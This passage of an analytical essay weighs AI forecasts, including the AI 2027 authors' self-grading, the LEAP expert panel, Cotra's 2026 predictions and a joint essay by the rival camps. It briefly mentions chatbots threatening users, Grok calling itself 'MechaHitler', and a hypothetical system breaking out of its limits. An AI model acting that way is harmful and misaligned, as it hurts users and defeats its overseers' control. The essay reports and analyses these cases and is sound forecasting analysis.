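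Acemoglu still doubts the products as well. He has dictated with the speech recognition program Dragon since 1997, after trouble with his hands. A recent version was advertised as 99% accurate, but he has to reread every message because the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence. He makes a related argument about AI agents in Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). An X-ray technician also takes patient histories, organises records and talks to colleagues, so an AI that processes the images takes over one task rather than the whole job.

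### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Acemoglu's forecast is one economist's calculation, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys many people as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

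*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts disagree a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. But the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics.

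The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from a round of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

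Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The panel's forecast includes a one-in-five chance that it won't, so the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This range is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. Panelists also had to predict what a majority of the panel would agree on, and a panelist might expect the technology several years before the agreement. The institute previously corrected its report after commenters on its introduction to the panel pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

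The experts surveyed think AI's impact by 2040 will most likely be that of a "technology of the century", an outcome they give a 35% chance. The survey places electricity at this level, which fits the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. The experts also give a combined 35% chance to the two levels above it, where the survey places agriculture and the rise of humans. Among people who answered in both rounds, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale in nine months, and the superforecasters' average moved about twice as far.

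Few of the panel's forecasts have come due. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field, since without them nobody can tell how well calibrated the forecasters are. The best early test is a question about METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Panelists predicted the longest horizon by the end of the year, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

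Their next forecast also looks too slow. The median expert expects an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2027, and at four months per doubling it would happen before the end of 2026. The experts may have expected the trend to break, or they may not have worked through the arithmetic. They have so far been too slow on this benchmark, but that is weak evidence about their forecasts for society, which depend on what people do with the models.

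### Marcus, Karpathy and the year of the agent

Critics of the AI industry have mostly made predictions about products. Their main target in 2025 was a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judged that this had not happened. Agents had become good at programming, but no comparable agents had appeared for other kinds of work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

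That verdict is reasonable for general office agents in 2025. It is weaker for the whole forecast, because Altman said only that the first agents "may" arrive, and because it leaves out programming, a large exception. A stuck menu is also evidence about a product's reliability, not about company output.

Two of the people Newport quotes agree that the industry promised too much, but they expect different things. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there had been "overpredictions" and that the period was better described as the "Decade of the Agent". He expects agents to work, but later than the industry promised. A decade that began in 2025 runs to about 2035, so it is too early to score his forecast. Good agents in 2026 would suggest that he was too cautious about the timing, but they would still be consistent with his view that agents will eventually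 work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, told Newport that agents built on these models would never deliver what the companies had promised. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he said. This is a claim about the technology itself, so better benchmark results count against it. The Mythos result is already some evidence against it, because a system built on a language model completed software tasks of about three hours four times out of five. That result doesn't settle whether such a system can do a whole job. Marcus's claim has no deadline, so later results could refute it but not confirm it.

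Marcus's shorter-range predictions are easier to date, but some are still hard to grade. For 2024, he forecast "modest lasting" adoption of AI by companies, and people who tried to score it disagreed about what he had predicted. Some thought it had plainly failed, since even slow-moving industries were rushing to put AI into their products. Others replied that a rush to try something is not lasting adoption, and that many of these projects might be gone in a year. The phrase could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last. A boom in trials counts against the first reading but is compatible with the second if most of the trials end.

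Nobody could settle the second reading at the end of 2024. Settling it requires following particular projects to see whether a firm that tried AI in one department later extended it to others or dropped it. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI today cannot show this, because a firm that dropped one project and started another gives the same answer as a firm that kept the first.

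## The fast-takeoff reply and its own record

The fast-takeoff camp gives little weight to surveys of ordinary firms because it thinks a small number of adopters will decide how AI changes the world. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's April essay, makes this case. Scott Alexander co-wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded to write *AI 2027*. The reply predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn most claims about what AI can't do. It also argues that AI is not diffusing slowly now, and most of that argument holds even if AI doesn't improve itself.

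### Which adopters set the pace

To support their claim about high-consequence tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor had cited about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

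Alexander and his co-writers reply that uses like these need an institution's approval. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the software and train its doctors, so even the boldest hospital moves carefully. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type in a treatment plan and ask whether it misses anything. Alexander, who is a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues do this. If he is right, the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and the cautious institutions they work for may barely know about it.

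The reply supports this with usage figures. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% used AI to help them code. "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be," the AI Futures Project wrote, and it later made the same remark about a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

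That remark is a forecast that anyone can test by asking the same people the same question again, and a single lower figure would refute it. But it hardly distinguishes the two camps, because Narayanan also expects AI to mediate most knowledge work eventually. The figure for doctors is far above the 12% or so who sought a chatbot's second opinion in the American Medical Association survey. Both figures are for roughly 2024, so much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys worded the question and who answered.

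Alexander and his co-writers also doubt that hours of use measure importance. They point out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a White House aide could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in one session. Some reporters suspected this had happened in April 2025, because the odd formula behind new American tariffs matched what four popular chatbots recommended. The government denied it. The anecdote proves little, but one use by a powerful person can matter more than many hours of use by office workers, and a survey of work hours would not show this.

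The most important part of the reply is its claim that the *AI 2027* story needs only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI, so little stops them from using their newest model at once. The Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, which *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no competing forecast for the military.

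If this is right, slow uptake by banks and hospitals is no evidence about whether AI research is speeding up. The research still may not speed up, because AI systems may need to learn from the outside world. The reply addresses this using Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars. According to the reply, a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that engineers needed reflect how much data AI systems require, and that requirement could fall. This is a fair point against any fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. But a teenager already has years of experience of seeing and moving, and the reply gives no evidence on how quickly AI will need less data.

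Both camps expect AI development to be automated gradually. Alexander and his co-writers say their model has no discontinuities, though its curves are very steep. A smooth rise in automation would therefore be consistent with both camps' forecasts.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded 2025

*AI 2027* makes many dated, numerical predictions, so it can be graded in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cannot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They concluded that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

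| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Faster-than-exponential growth | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
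| AI R&D uplift | Rising from early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story had started |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The time horizon has two grades because the originally published graph contained an error. Actual progress was on pace with a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but a third slower than the line readers saw. The lower grade seems the right one for a public forecast, since nobody outside the project could have relied on the central run.

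Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to stop that topic from dominating. This lowered their score to between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

AI 2027 correctly predicted that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change their profession. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo call this a potential counterexample, because users had provoked only some of the behaviour. They concede that a few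 of the successful predictions, such as companies writing documents to govern their models' behaviour, were already true when AI 2027 was published.

In a July 2026 note on the same post, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate of the pace to "more like 75%". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the August rise may come from a change in method, because the update dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses.

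The failed predictions in the August grading were mostly about society. The largest numerical error was in how many people name AI as an important issue in polls. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the story also had China's government merge its AI projects in mid-2026 and make computing power a priority. As far as the authors know, this has not happened.

### Newman's objection and the 17% figure

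The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. An outside critic, Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, objected that the 65% combines measures of very different importance. Benchmark scores and data centre construction pull it up, he argued, but are weak evidence of AI's effects in the world. He thought the most important part of the forecast was AI R&D uplift, since a fast takeoff depends on it, and the forecasters' own figure for that was only 17%.

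Kokotajlo answered that the figure is so low because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when it was written. In an invented example, the story begins with an uplift of 1.10, reality begins at 1.00, and both rise by 0.01 a month. After ten months reality reaches 1.10, where the story began, so its measured pace is zero even though both rose at the same rate. Kokotajlo says something like this happened, with uplift rising at close to the expected rate from a lower starting point. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure rests on an educated guess.

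Newman accepted the clarification and corrected his post. The correction supports the slope but involves admitting a mistake about the level of the variable that matters most to the fast-takeoff view. The AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. Before that trial, the project had little to go on except people's impressions of their own speed, which the trial suggests are poor evidence.

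Kokotajlo also pointed to revenue, which he considers closely related to real-world capability and which had by then passed the *AI 2027* prediction. Newman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was very high for such a young technology but very low compared with what the benchmarks implied. Both have a point, since the revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, and the gap Newman describes is the one Narayanan and Kapoor predicted between what models can do and what people get from them.

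### Dates that moved out and came back

The *AI 2027* group's forecasts moved later during 2025. Lifland's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031 at publication in April. He moved it to 2033 in July, after the METR trial and corrections to the group's model, and to 2035 in November.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

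In their August update, Lifland and colleagues added a simple way to estimate that date from coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that an automated coder would need 20, and that the excess over 1 would double every five months. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. That date depends a lot on today's uplift, and the evidence on it conflicts. Anthropic's staff gave estimates averaging 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. An uplift of 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and 1.2 moves it to spring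 2029.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029.

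The measure on which they graded themselves worst in February became, nine months later, their main reason for shorter forecasts. It helps that the new estimate comes from outside the group, but its range is wide and the 80% is a guess. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

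Moving a date when evidence arrives is good forecasting, but since April 2025 the group's forecasts have put the great change closer, then further away, then next year. Since August, the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down and nothing happens in 2027, the group can say that the condition wasn't met. This resembles Narayanan's "unless and until", but the exception is clearer.

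### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR in early 2026, takes the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously and makes numerical predictions. Reviewing her 2025 forecasts in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the leading companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion in December 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the miss may come from a low 2024 baseline in the survey she answered.

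Her median forecasts for the end of 2026, made on 14 January, included a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by then and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI systems. She wrote that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen by the end of the year.

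Cotra's time horizon forecast lasted only weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative. The estimate was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's tasks can't measure horizons that long, so it may never be possible to score this forecast properly.

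She had also listed five kinds of work, with one task in each that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year (about 80%) and a harder one that it probably would not (about 20%). In August she scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence, with a lot of help from two AI models:

| Work | Task at about 80% | Task at about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |
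| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
| Game design | Passable visual novel (a simple story game): probably done | An excellent text game: not yet |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

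Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The journal-paper milestone was ambiguous because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write it up alone. By late November, thezvi had reported in *AI #196* a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge, but because the proof has a human co-author, it does not resolve her question about papers written from scratch.

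The results on individual tasks fit the normal-technology view better than the average does. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and made the least progress on the wedding task, which involves suppliers, guests and months of small decisions. Cotra attributes the wedding result to weak reliability and judgement. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI, so a 30% to 50% lead on this list probably overstates the lead on ordinary work.

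### The scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

The longest test of this camp's methods is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo went through it year by year with the editor Clara Collier, who reports his verdict in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026).

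He had predicted the order and approximate years of the main technical steps. Text predictors would become chatbots, chatbots would learn to reason in written notes to themselves, and groups of AI agents would then work together and check one another. He also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, but placed them two years later than they happened. He was less accurate about the physical world, expecting new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

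His worst misses were about politics. He expected AI propaganda to spread so widely that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would be using separate internet services with separate AI systems. He admits that he was basically wrong about this, although he thinks it is hard to know how much AI propaganda there is. He underestimated ordinary use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and he now counts billions. He also predicted no GDP growth from AI by 2026, and he cites this as evidence that he never exaggerated its economic effects.

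This record supports taking the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* seriously. The social forecasts deserve less trust, particularly because the August 2026 grading showed the same weakness, with both public opinion and China's government departing from the scenario. Even the technical record is limited evidence. Kokotajlo points out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his earlier scenario but more technological transitions, including AI taking over AI research.

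The scenario's mixed record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technology is easier to predict than its social effects, but slow diffusion is also a prediction about how people and institutions will behave. Kokotajlo underestimated chatbot use, which shows that such predictions can also underestimate how quickly people adopt a technology.

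## How to grade a forecast of slowness

The two camps often read the same figure in opposite ways. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, which Sarma and colleagues list among the signs that AI may spread faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chart that made this figure famous may be the most misleading item in the debate. It compares ChatGPT with Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, which are of little use until other people join, with Spotify, which at first admitted only invited users, and with Netflix, which began with few titles and charged a subscription. They think the early users were mainly curious people trying an app everyone was talking about. A year later, they say, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled to 200 million users.

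### Choosing a measure and a comparison

Both sides accept the 100 million figure. Narayanan and Kapoor think it measures deployment and a little adoption, and they want to know how long people use the product and what for. They also explain why AI seems to spread so fast. In the 1990s, the price of a computer often put people off, so they tried the web at work or at a friend's house and already knew how to use it when they bought their own computer. AI companies release each new capability to everyone at once, so users constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion feel dramatically faster but has probably sped it up only slightly.

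Some forecasts only seem to conflict. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other its economic effects.

The camps also care about different users. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated what limits the pace of AI. Cotra said that replacing every last job would take a long time, because the timing depends on the most conservative adopters. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially harmful ones that regulation and customers' preferences would not restrain. An average across firms suits the question of when every job will be replaced, but hers calls for a close look at the most aggressive users.

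Some measures also change meaning as AI improves. Steve Newman had proposed tracking the share of real software issues on the code-hosting site GitHub that are solved by AI instead of people. Cotra pointed out that once AI can fix one type of issue, people will hand it every issue of that type, leaving only those it can't solve. The share of remaining issues that AI solves could then be low even while its abilities grow.

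The choice of which past technology to compare AI with matters as much as the choice of measure. Electricity took about forty years to bring large economic gains, so almost any AI figure from 2026 looks early by comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is closer to social media, search and smartphones, which took off within years. It also objects that the survey behind their comparison with personal computers leaves out use inside firms' own software, and so probably misses the heaviest users. More broadly, it argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions and proves nothing about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, because their economic forecast is largely about institutions. The reply concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be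 unrecognisable in 2035.

Sarma and colleagues raise a harder problem for the comparison with electricity, which is that a capable enough AI system might help with its own deployment, whereas electric motors never helped to redesign factories. If that happens, neither electricity nor the smartphone will be much of a guide. Until then, the smartphone is a fair comparison for how many people try AI, and electricity for how long firms take to reorganise.

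### Decades, and a thesis that is almost tautological

Early evidence can disprove a forecast that AI's effects will take decades, but it can't confirm one. If AI put a large share of people out of work in 2027, the forecast would already be wrong. If little changes in 2027, that would fit the forecast, but it would also fit a forecast of upheaval in 2035.

Economic statistics don't help much here. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, and the gains appear in the statistics only later. Weak productivity figures are therefore consistent with a technology that is spreading slowly and with one that is about to raise productivity. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the dispute about diffusion "may be difficult to resolve incrementally". They are more hopeful about the dispute over whether today's methods can reach AGI,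 where they expect training runs costing $10 billion or more to be informative.

Narayanan proposes grading whole worldviews. He told Cotra that yes-or-no forecasting questions tend to be very narrow, and suggested that people with different views set out indicators, gather data and then judge how well each view matches the data. This would suit claims such as his own that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, which he admits is too imprecise for a forecasting site. But the people who would do the judging already disagree about whether ChatGPT spread quickly.

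Grading a forecast of slowness also requires an outcome that would count as failure. A reader commenting in German on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked what would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as variants of normal technology.

Narayanan's exchange with Cotra gives this objection some support. She described a world in which chief executives are in charge only on paper, because competition forces them to let AI make the decisions. "I think we're definitely headed for that world," he said, comparing it to how no company today can compete without the internet. He expects the change to take decades, so its speed seems to be what makes it normal.

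*AI is Not Normal Technology* finds a related problem in the claim that AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help. Any improvement in AI also improves the people using it, so the claim is roughly true by definition. A scorer can still test it in a particular field by comparing AI alone with AI plus a trained person. In chess, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the paper, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

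Narayanan and Kapoor defend their almost tautological thesis by arguing that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This explains why they thought the thesis was worth publishing, but it gives a scorer nothing to check, so only the specific claims attached to the thesis can be graded.

### The workshop that looked for a disagreement

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. They tried to find near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. The camps disagreed wildly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years overlapped a great deal.

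Carlini then drafted an essay on what they had in common, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By "strong AGI" the group meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, including learning, adapting and working autonomously. Their shared forecasts were these:

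| Forecast | Date | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing benchmarks | Next few years | All believe it |
| One AI system does so on every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | 2027 or 2028 | Possible |
| AI can't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | None would be "that surprised" |
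| AI remains unusable where safety demands very high assurance | 2029 | Possible |
| Strong AGI has not arrived | Start of 2029 | Probable |
| The world looks basically as it did in 2025, people still do most work, and AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Probable |
| AI spreads fairly gradually, and people whose tasks it automates can switch to others | Until strong AGI | Broadly agreed |
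| AI is at least as big a deal as the internet | None | All agree |
| If strong AGI arrives and comes into use, the results are not normal | Within a decade | All agree |

Some of these forecasts are almost impossible to get wrong. If AI books flights perfectly in 2029, the group can say they had only written that failure would not surprise them. The forecasts for early 2029 are firmer. The clause about new science is the most at risk of being wrong, because AI agents had already settled open questions in mathematics by August 2026.

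The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" with the forecast about strong AGI, since their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is narrower than strong AGI, but an uneventful 2028 would now be much harder to reconcile with their view. The two camps may therefore no longer agree on a forecast they both signed in 2025.

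The two groups disagree about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, or until about 2075. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will fix the kind of unreliability that spoils a flight booking, plausibly within five years and probably within ten.

The last row of the table has an answer for the German-speaking reader. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is a demanding condition, and neither strong AGI that a company kept to itself nor a severe employment shock from weaker AI would meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think their framework might still help if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

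### Why shared successes prove little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, shows why the overlap is such a problem for a scorer. Applied to the two camps, it says:

new odds = old odds × (probability the normal-technology view gave to what happened ÷ probability the fast-takeoff view gave to it)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the two views and treats them as the only options. The probabilities below are invented, because Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give any.

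| Invented prediction | Normal-technology view | Fast-takeoff view | Chance the normal view is right if it comes true | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Unemployment is still ordinary two years after a company automates its AI research | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |

If the prediction about 2029 comes true, the odds change by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the reader learns almost nothing. If the prediction about unemployment fails, the odds change by a factor of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, which turns even odds into 7 to 1 against the normal-technology view. If it comes true, the odds in that view's favour triple.

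Ten successes as weak as the one about 2029 would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if they were independent, slightly more than one success on the unemployment question would. But they would rarely be independent. Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and law firms may reflect the same caution about unreliable software, so ten such results are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

The formula also compares only two views. If both had given a 5% chance to something that then happened, the odds would not change, although both forecasts would have done badly.

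### When fear slows deployment

Some outcomes are hard to grade because both camps can claim them. When a company holds back a powerful system because it fears what the system or its users might do, as AI companies did in 2026, deployment slows. That seems to fit the normal-technology forecast, but the cause is a danger of the kind the other camp warned about.

Delays like this can fit Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, in which companies and governments can intervene at every stage. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson described an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation as normal for a new technology, citing American meatpacking and coal mining. He thinks the normal-technology case fits much of the evidence so far.

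Thompson nevertheless considers AI abnormal where safety is concerned. By Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he argues that AI's risks emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee, so governments are justified in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They explain that their forecast about jobs rests on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

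In the same reply they call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, and warn that the alternative is extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. So they could blame a ban on bad policy, which makes a ban hard to count against them.

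A scorer has to ask why a delay happened. If a company waits because its product makes mistakes, customers distrust it or a regulator wants trials, the delay supports the forecast of slow diffusion. If the company waits because its system breaks out of its limits, the delay counts against the claim that control doesn't seem particularly hard. That delay is only weak evidence about diffusion, because nobody finds out how quickly customers would have adopted the product. A deliberate slowdown also leaves the fast-takeoff forecasts untested, since the AI Futures Project now excludes that case.

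Narayanan does not rule out a pause. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI talked high school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to screen the materials needed to make the virus, but he "could see some version of a pause being warranted". The evidence would have to be compelling, and openly available models would have to lag behind the best ones, because otherwise a pause would not keep the capability from attackers.

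### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan was unusually specific with Cotra about what evidence would change his view. She asked about a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. "That would definitely be a big shift," he answered. He said that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week, and people had since learned about half a dozen barriers, such as unreliability, cost and prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent). If developers overcame all of them in one or two years, "even for one application", that would significantly change his evaluation.

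Judging whether any assistant has met this description requires evidence on agents, and the forecast window closes at the end of 2026. The phrase "even for one application" makes the description easier to meet, because a coding agent might qualify without being able to book a flight.

He named other observations that would count against him:

- An agent that is too slow and expensive to sell but reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding. He called this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
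- A real-world skill that developers build mostly in a lab, such as driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- Records from inside AI companies showing that staff defer to AI across broad areas, with AI acting as a team lead and moving significant sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views.
- Attackers gaining more than defenders in cybersecurity as models improve. This would convince him that some level of capability might call for the brakes.

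The *AI 2027* team gave no comparable list in the joint essay, but it has changed its forecast dates in response to METR's findings on how much AI speeds up coding and research. The joint essay also suggests a possible test. In it, the team treats RE-Bench and HCAST, which measure how well AI does research engineering and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. If models beat experts on both for several years while research at the AI companies hardly sped up, that would be strong evidence against the team's forecast.

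Sarma and colleagues propose thresholds that come from neither camp. They think planners should revise the assumptions behind slow forecasts if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. But they caution that more automation need not mean faster progress, since it may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

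### Five grades

Each grade applies to a claim as first worded, with its original time horizon. The examples come from forecasts whose results are known or whose dates are clear.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The date has passed, or the claim describes a continuing state, and evidence that could have contradicted it agrees with it | Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that text predictors would become chatbots |
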